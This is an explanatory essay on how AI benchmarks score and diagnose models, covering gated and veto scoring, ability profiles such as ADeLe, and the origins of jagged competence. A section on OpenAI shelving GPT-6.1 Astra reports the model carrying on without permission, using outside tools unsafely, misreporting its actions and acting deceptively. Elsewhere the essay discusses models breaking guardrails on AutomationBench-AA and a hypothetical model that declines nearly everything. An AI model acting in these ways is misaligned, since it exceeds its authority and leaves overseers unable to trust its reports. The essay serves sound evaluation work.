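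The net score suits someone for whom a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good. Other users can set their own penalty by counting each wrong answer as $k$ times as harmful as a right answer is helpful. On the revised questions, Artificial Analysis gives Claude Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, which implies 22 wrong answers in 100. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58 right and about 5 wrong. With the adjusted penalty, Fable scores $68-22k$ and Carbon about $58-5k$, so Carbon is ahead when $k$ is above roughly 0.6. Fable is the better model for brainstorming quiz questions that someone will check. For drug doses I'd want a $k$ far above 1, which favours Carbon.

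### When one violation sets a task to zero

Some benchmarks mix behaviour into the score for each task. In gated scoring, one violation sets the whole task to zero, as on AutomationBench-AA when a model breaks a guardrail by changing the wrong record. If $v$ is the share of tasks with a violation and $s$ is the average score on the remaining tasks, then

$$\text{gated score}=(1-v)\,s$$

Suppose a task scores zero if the model breaks a guardrail. Model J breaks one in 30% of tasks and meets 90% of the objectives in the rest. Model K never breaks one but meets only 63% of its objectives. Both score 63. A reader who knew only the total might call both mediocre at office work, when J is very good at it but often breaks guardrails. A buyer might fix J's problem by limiting which records it can change, but that wouldn't help K meet more objectives.

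Harvey LAB-AA, which Artificial Analysis runs with the legal AI company Harvey, gives a task a score of zero if the model's work contains a material hallucination. The model reads the documents of a legal case and writes memos, summaries or contract changes, which three judge models grade against a list of criteria. Artificial Analysis added the zero-score rule after Harvey's studies of lawyers' preferences, in which the lawyers named hallucinations as a main reason for preferring one thorough answer to another.

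"Hallucination" means something different here than in AA-Omniscience. It covers contradicting the case documents, attributing to a document something it doesn't contain, and making specific claims about the case that have no basis in the file. One judge model lists possible false statements, and another re-examines each and can dismiss it. Neither checks citations of statutes or case law, so a model could invent a precedent without triggering the gate.

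The gate is only one reason for a low score on this benchmark. As on GDP.pdf, the headline figure counts only work that meets every criterion, and a typical task has 55 criteria. A model with a 98% chance of meeting each one, independently, would meet them all on 33% of tasks. If a tenth of its work also contained a material hallucination, the gate would lower its score to about 30%. In this example, the all-or-nothing rule removes 67 points and the gate removes 3. The original version had no gate, and its top score was still only 14.2%, by Claude Fable 5, according to Artificial Analysis.

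Artificial Analysis publishes enough detail to tell these causes apart. It reports the share of criteria met before the gate applies, the number of hallucinations per task, and the gated score with one or two missed criteria allowed. For the model in the example, allowing one miss would raise the score from 30% to 63%, and allowing two would raise it to 81%. GPT-6.2 Astra at medium effort averages 0.03 material hallucinations per task on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard. The gate can therefore have zeroed at most about 3% of its submissions for hallucinations, and nearly all the marks it lost must be due to missed criteria.

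### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

A gate acts on single tasks, and the results still go into an average. A minimum standard applies to the whole model, so if the model falls short on one measure, its other results don't count. OpenAI made a decision of this kind in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done, as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

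In OpenAI's tests, the model sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and misreported its actions. Mint reports that it was also more deceptive than its predecessor. It had improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard, but NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that this gain didn't make up for the failures.

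The improvement and the failures may have the same source. A model that pushes past obstacles will finish more tasks, but it will also push past some obstacles someone put there on purpose. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Jain described the balance as difficult. Most benchmarks check only whether the model finished the task, so the extra persistence would look like progress on them.

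An average could easily have hidden the problem. Suppose an index gives 5% of its weight to a measure of conduct, about the weight the Artificial Analysis index gives to not hallucinating. If a new model gains 3 points on everything else and loses 40 on conduct, its overall score rises by 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 40 = 0.85 points, so the model would appear to have improved.

The press accounts are all based on one Wall Street Journal report, and they give neither the test scores nor the level OpenAI required. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra missed that level by a little or a lot, or how sure OpenAI could be that it had missed at all. The decision was also less final than "shelved" suggests, because OpenAI kept refining the underlying model and launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

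### When one failure should outweigh every strength

A veto makes sense when no amount of good work could make up for the harm. Suppose each finished task is worth $20 to a firm, and the model oversteps its authority once in 200 tasks. If each incident costs $500 to fix, the average cost is $2.50 a task, which the firm can subtract from the benefit. If each incident wipes out a database worth $1 million, the average cost is $5,000 a task. No improvement in the model's writing or coding would cover that, and the firm would lose money unless incidents were rarer than 1 in 50,000 tasks.

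Misreporting its own actions should disqualify a model sooner than most other faults, because users rely on those reports to catch the other faults. If a model changes the wrong record and reports it, someone can change it back. Misreporting is worse in a model that is otherwise strong, because people give it longer tasks and more access and check it less.

Guessing is a weaker reason to veto a model. Jackson and colleagues argue that a model should never make up facts, but that in coding an attempt that might not work can be useful. A hallucination rate of 88% is a good reason not to rely on a model for facts nobody will check, but it shouldn't rule the model out for programming, where tests will catch most bad guesses.

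A veto can turn a small measurement error into a different decision. Suppose a developer allows violations in at most 5% of tasks and tests each model on 200 tasks, so it rejects any model with 11 or more violations. A model with a true rate of 4% will fail 18% of the time, and one with a true rate of 6% will pass 34% of the time. With ten independent standards like this, a model with a true rate of 4% on each would fail at least one 86% of the time.

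Retesting a model on new tasks before rejecting it would cut the good model's chance of rejection to about 3%, but the bad model would then get through 57% of the time. Which error is worse depends on the decision. A developer that wrongly holds back a model loses some weeks of sales, while one that wrongly releases it may not be able to undo the damage, so I think OpenAI was right to treat a narrow miss as a miss. A law firm choosing software has less reason to be so strict about one practice area on Harvey LAB-AA, because each area has five tasks and a single hallucination can take 20 points off its score.

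Vetoes can also favour models that do very little. Model H, which declines nearly everything, would meet any limit on the hallucination rate, and an agent that asked permission before every action would never exceed its authority. A limit on bad conduct therefore needs an accompanying minimum for useful work.

For rare and very serious acts, a count of violations makes a poor pass mark. A model that behaves perfectly in 300 test runs could have a true violation rate as high as 1%, and showing that the rate is below 1 in 50,000 would take about 150,000 clean runs. A failure is much more informative. If the true rate were 1 in 50,000, the chance of seeing any incidents in 300 runs would be only 0.6%. One incident is therefore enough to reject the model, provided that someone has read the transcript and confirmed that the violation was real and not a grader's mistake.

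## What a confirmed weakness consists of and what it predicts

Suppose a model solves 60% of the 200 tasks in an office-work benchmark, while models at its overall level usually solve 75%. Suppose also that the tasks, the harness and the scoring rule are sound. The gap is more than four standard errors, so the model is worse at something than its overall level would predict, but the score doesn't show what that is. Office tasks require reading long documents, interpreting charts, doing arithmetic and remembering instructions. A company that wants to know whether the model will fail at its own work has to find out which of these the model does badly.

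### Sorting the failures

A tester can first sort the tasks by what they require. In this invented example, half involve long documents and half involve charts.

| | No charts | Charts |
|---|---|---|
| Short documents | 64 of 80 solved (80%) | 10 of 20 solved (50%) |
| Long documents | 15 of 20 solved (75%) | 31 of 80 solved (39%) |

Charts are more likely than document length to be the model's problem. It scores 74% on short documents and 46% on long ones, but most of the long documents contain charts and most of the short ones don't, so sorting by length alone exaggerates the effect of length. Among tasks without charts, the model scores only 5 points lower on long documents than on short ones. Charts lower its score by 30 points on short documents and 36 on long ones.

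Two of the four groups have only 20 tasks, so their percentages have a standard error of about 10 points. Changing one demand at a time gives a firmer answer. The tester can take the 80 long tasks with charts, replace each chart with a table of the same numbers, and leave everything else unchanged. If the model now solves 58 of them instead of 31, charts caused most of the failures. If it solves 33, something else did. The tester should also run another model on both versions, because tables might make the tasks easier for any model.

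The tester then needs fresh tasks, because a real weakness should show up again on tasks that weren't used to find it. Sorting failures by ten different demands can produce a large gap by chance. Even if none of the ten mattered and each split the 200 tasks in half, the largest gap in failure rate between halves would typically be about 13 points.

If it does, the diagnosis predicts more than the original score did. This model should struggle with illustrated annual reports, even when the task isn't office work, but do reasonably well on contracts.

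### ADeLe

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) generalizes this kind of sorting into a method called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels").

The method starts with rubrics that experts wrote for 18 scales, including reasoning, attention, comprehension and knowledge of various sciences. A language model uses the rubrics to rate how much of each ability each question demands. The first version covers 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*.

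The analysis then plots a curve for each model and scale, showing how often the model succeeds at each level of demand. On the reasoning scale, a model might solve 95% of questions at level 1, then 85%, 60%, 30% and 10% at level 5. Questions that demand a lot of reasoning often demand a lot of knowledge too, so the analysis has to control for the other scales, as with length and charts above.

By a common convention, the model's ability level is the point on the curve where success falls to 50%, which here is about level 3.3. METR's time horizon uses the same convention, and ADeLe has a scale similar to METR's, "Volume", for how long a task would take a person. The ADeLe Team thinks a single scale of this kind can't explain or predict much.

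The method predicts the result on a new question by comparing the question's 18 ratings with the model's 18 levels. The ADeLe Team measures accuracy with AUROC, the probability that the method gave a higher chance of success to a question the model solved than to one it failed. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect predictor would score 1.

| | New questions from familiar tasks | Questions from unfamiliar tasks |
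|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Average of 15 models | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The small drop on unfamiliar tasks is encouraging, because a diagnosis is most useful for work that no benchmark covers. But AUROC measures only how well the predictions are ordered, so a method could rank questions well and still overestimate every chance of success by 20 percentage points.

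The 15 models are also old. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that much stronger ones have appeared since and is asking for help with new versions of the scales. If a current model solves nearly everything at the highest level of demand, its curve never falls to 50% and the method can't give it a level.

The ratings can also show which abilities a benchmark tests. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks are claimed to test with those their questions measured. The two sets did not overlap for nine of the benchmarks. The highest overlap was 40%, for SciBench, a set of science problems.

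### Weaknesses that every model shares

The ADeLe Team prefers fixed scales to factor analysis, which infers abilities from the differences between models. If nearly all models of a generation have an ability, or nearly all lack it, factor analysis won't detect it because the models hardly differ in it. Suppose forty models all score between 4% and 6% at reading clocks. All of them have a severe weakness, but it explains almost none of the differences between them, and their residuals would also be close to zero.

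One study found three factors in language models, while another found only one. The ADeLe Team blames the difference on changing models and narrow sets of tests. It makes a similar complaint about the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose scale can shift as Epoch AI adds models and benchmarks.

Fixed scales avoid this problem but depend on the experts who choose them. The ADeLe Team replies that the initial choice matters little as long as someone checks how well the scales predict real results.

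### Matching models to jobs

*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) uses the same approach to compare models with jobs. The researchers wrote rubrics for their own set of 18 abilities, with levels from 0 to 5, and had GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rate 19,535 benchmark questions. They dropped two abilities on which the two models' ratings hardly agreed. They merged the other 16 into eight dimensions, because questions that require one ability often require several others.

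The team then estimated levels for six models from Google and OpenAI. One unit in the last column corresponds to one level of demand.

| Dimension | Questions that need it | Correct answers on those questions | Average level of the six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (general knowledge) | 99% | 59% | 5.6 |
| Social cognition | 42% | 65% | 4.1 |
| Language | 100% | 59% | 4.0 |
| Information integration and control | 100% | 59% | 3.7 |
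| Episodic memory | 50% | 56% | 3.2 |
| Action planning and simulation | 94% | 57% | 2.0 |
| Instrumental reasoning | 92% | 57% | 1.2 |
| Object permanence (keeping track of things out of sight) | 36% | 46% | 0.3 |

All six models had much the same strengths and weaknesses, with planning, instrumental reasoning and object permanence consistently their lowest scores. They differed more in how well they scored overall. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 3.7 across the dimensions, while four of the others averaged about 2.6 to 2.9. Its biggest lead was in planning, where it scored 4.25 and the next-best model scored 2.37.

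The similar shape of the models' profiles is weaker evidence of shared weaknesses than it seems. Prunty and colleagues warn that a level 4 on one scale isn't equivalent to a level 4 on another. If the rubric for object permanence is stricter than the one for language, every model will look worse at object permanence. The lead in planning doesn't have this problem, because both models are scored on the same scale.

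The three lowest dimensions are also the hardest to tell apart. Nearly every question needs both general knowledge and instrumental reasoning, and the models did about equally well on the questions that need each (59% and 57%). The gap of more than four levels between these dimensions therefore depends on how the statistical model attributes failures to each dimension.

For the jobs, 410 employees each picked their five most important work activities and divided 100 points among the abilities that each one needs. The points become weights, and the standard suitability score is

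$$\log S=\sum_k w_k c_k$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of ability $k$ for the activity and $c_k$ is the model's level. This is a weighted average, so strengths make up for weaknesses. Suppose an activity gives half its weight to general knowledge, 30% to planning and 20% to object permanence. A model with the average levels in the table would score about 3.5. If its object permanence were as good as its language, the score would rise only to 4.2, even if the job was impossible without that ability. The formula has a setting that gives weak abilities more influence, but a user has to choose it.

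Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities. Employees gave most activities similar weights, so a model's relative strengths and weaknesses made little difference to which model looked best. The main exceptions were social activities such as building rapport, where GPT-4o mini moved to the top of the middle group.

Nobody has checked these suitability scores against real work. Prunty and colleagues tested the method on 20 simulated models whose abilities they knew. The estimated rankings correlated at 0.91 with the true ones and ordered 90% of pairs correctly. But they used the same equations to simulate the answers and to analyse them, so the test shows that the method works if its assumptions are true. The team calls the scores a guide to what is worth piloting, not a probability of success.

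The profiles also leave out much of office work. Most of the questions are text only, and the models worked without the tools or external memory that a business would probably give them. Employees rarely chose object permanence, perhaps because people don't notice when they use it.

### Is "knowledge work" a separate ability?

Many rankings have a separate score for professional or economically useful work. In *One Capability or Many?*, Louis Yiven Zhu of Oxford University tested whether benchmarks of this kind measure a distinct ability. He used a July 2026 copy of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, with 421 model configurations (a model at one effort setting) and 12 benchmarks. The main tests use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12.

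Four of the benchmarks count as economic. Models produce professional work for GDPval, do software tasks in Terminal-Bench v2.1, and use tools to handle requests while following a company's rules in τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking. Before he looked at the data, Zhu stated four hypotheses, one of them in two parts, and set a threshold for each.

| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
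| One factor dominates | More than 50% of shared variation | 74.5% | Yes |
| That factor follows release date | Date explains at least 30% of it | 50.5% | Yes |
| Removing the date trend shrinks its share | By at least 15 points | 14.9 points | No |
| The economic benchmarks form their own factor | All four follow it, with loadings of at least 0.40 | No second factor | No |
| Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | Clear gain overall, and a gain on most of the four | Clear gain overall and on three of the four | Yes |

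The near miss in the third row means little, because the 95% interval runs from a rise of 5 points to a drop of 33. Zhu also admits setting that threshold after misreading Kearns's results. According to his own file records, he saved the plan 59 minutes before he collected the data, but he didn't deposit it publicly until later.

The results in the last two rows conflict. In the structural test, a second factor counts only if it explains more variation than random numbers would. With 96 configurations, it had to explain 1.57 benchmarks' worth of variation, and it explained 0.91. In the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11, using either their average or three factors extracted from them. The average accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and the three factors accounted for 81%. The typical error fell from 0.47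 to 0.43 standard deviations.

Both results can be true, because a pattern too faint to count as a factor can still improve predictions slightly. The three factors also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks, by slightly more on average, so the improvement isn't specific to economic benchmarks. With two prediction methods based on decision trees, the single average did better than the three factors, though those methods were less accurate overall.

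The evidence gives little support to a general ability at knowledge work. A model's average on other benchmarks already predicts most of its score on an economic one. When Zhu forced the data into three factors, the four economic benchmarks loaded on the same one, but so did AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall. Its loading of 0.69 was higher than those of τ²-Bench (0.50) and τ³-Banking (0.54), so "work" is a doubtful name for what these tests share.

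A buyer should therefore be wary of assuming that a low score on one workplace test means a low score on another. Gemini 4 Carbon's very different results on AutomationBench-AA and AA-Briefcase also suggest caution. The separate scores are still worth reading because about a fifth of the variation in them can't be predicted from the other benchmarks, though some of that fifth is measurement error. Zhu never hid all four economic benchmarks at once, so his results don't show whether the four add any information as a group, and he didn't compare any of them with real work.

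A narrower weakness, at producing finished professional work, may be more consistent. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had one of the largest shortfalls on GDPval compared with what its other scores predicted. Judges on GDPval compare such work from different models, as they do on AA-Briefcase, where Carbon fell behind. Two results from one developer are only a hint, but they fit this weakness better than a general weakness at office tasks. Prunty and colleagues' profiles show no sign of it, since they rate Gemini 3.1 Pro best of six models for every activity. However, the other five were mostly small or older models, so Gemini could have this weakness and still rank first.

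### Where real weaknesses come from

One possible cause of a confirmed weakness is that the developer put its training effort elsewhere. The evidence for this is mostly circumstantial. The "Claudiness" pattern matches what Anthropic was working on, and some weaknesses were fixed quickly, such as the hallucination rates of Google's models, which fell sharply. A weakness with this cause predicts little about the next version, because the developer can decide to fix it.

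Another possible cause is that the model only partly learned a simpler skill that the task depends on. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, studied this in very small neural networks on an artificial task. The network sees a series of boards, each with four records that put weights into five slots. The simpler skill is to add up the weights in each slot. The harder skill is to predict what kind of board comes next, which depends on whether the total in slot 1 is low, medium or high, and on something the network has to remember from earlier boards.

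Tsiokos trained networks only to make the prediction, then checked whether a simple classifier could recover the totals from their internal state. For slot 1, the classifier's accuracy rose from 26–37% before training to 97–98% after. For the other four slots, which don't matter for the prediction, it fell from 24–37% to 5–10%. The networks had learned the part of the simpler skill that they needed, though imperfectly.

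On average, the networks' predictions had less than a thirtieth of the error that Tsiokos allowed, but on certain sequences of boards the error was about twelve times the limit. A later set of networks misread 473 boards. Of these, 433 had a slot-1 total at or right next to a cutoff between low, medium and high, although only 4% of all boards do.

Further experiments changed one thing at a time, with three networks in each condition:

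- Some networks learned to output the totals but didn't use that output for the prediction. Connecting the two cut misread boards from between 331 and 725 per network to between 39 and 117.
- Networks that received the exact totals as numbers misread 10 to 317 boards. When each possible total had its own input instead, they misread at most two.
- A single further training step on the prediction alone damaged a component that had computed all 1,555 test cases correctly. Afterwards, it got between 5 and 518 right. When Tsiokos stopped the prediction training from changing that component, it stayed perfect.

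Some networks failed on certain sequences even with exact totals, so a partly learned skill doesn't explain every failure. The networks had about 40,000 parameters, and Tsiokos leaves open whether larger systems behave the same way.

If they do, testers should look for failures where a small mistake in the simpler skill changes the final answer. A model that has to send invoices over $10,000 to a manager might do well on average but still misroute invoices for $9,990 and $10,010. A new version might also lose an ability that the old one had because, as the last experiment showed, training on one skill can damage another that it depends on.

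### Why users can't see the gaps

Most users never run tests like these, so they have to guess from a model's average score whether it can do the task in front of them. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) analyses this problem mathematically, without data from real systems.

He compares an AI model's knowledge to a bridge, with pylons at the points where it knows the answer and planks that sag in between. Suppose the spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing spends 80% of the walk on the long ones, so the average weighted by distance walked is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. The 5-metre average might therefore mislead a person who feels safe only on spans under 6 metres.

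In the full version, tasks lie along a line and the AI model knows the answers at randomly scattered points, on average $\lambda$ of them per unit of length. For a task at $x$ between known points $a$ and $b$, the expected squared error is

$$\sigma^2(x)=\frac{(x-a)(b-x)}{b-a}$$

The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. The average gap is $1/\lambda$, but the gap around a randomly chosen task averages $2/\lambda$, because long gaps contain more tasks. A user's average error is therefore $1/(3\lambda)$, twice the value calculated from the average gap.

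A better AI model has more known points, which shortens all the gaps in proportion, so its errors get smaller but stay just as uneven. With twice as many pylons, the spans would be 1 and 4 metres, and the walker would still spend 80% of the time on the long ones.

Gans then sets the value of using an answer at $1-\sigma^2(x)/q$, where $q$ is how much error the user can tolerate, and the value of not using it at zero. A user who can't see the error on each task has to accept every answer or none, and breaks even when $q=1/(3\lambda)$. At that tolerance, his formulas imply that a user who can see the error and skips the bad answers gets a value of about 0.34 per task, where a perfect answer is worth 1.

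The error doubles if the benchmark gives short and long gaps equal weight. A benchmark that drew tasks in the proportions users meet them would give the right average. Users might also ask mostly about subjects the model knows well, since developers have good reason to train on common requests. But a user can't tell from an average, even a correct one, which of today's tasks will go wrong.

A prediction based on each task's demands could help with that, even at ADeLe's accuracy. Suppose a model solves 80% of a firm's tasks, and the predictions have an AUROC of 0.80. If the firm withholds the quarter of tasks that the model is predicted to be least likely to solve, the failure rate on the rest drops from 20% to about 11% (assuming the predictions follow bell curves). Its staff would do the withheld tasks themselves, including many that the model would have solved.
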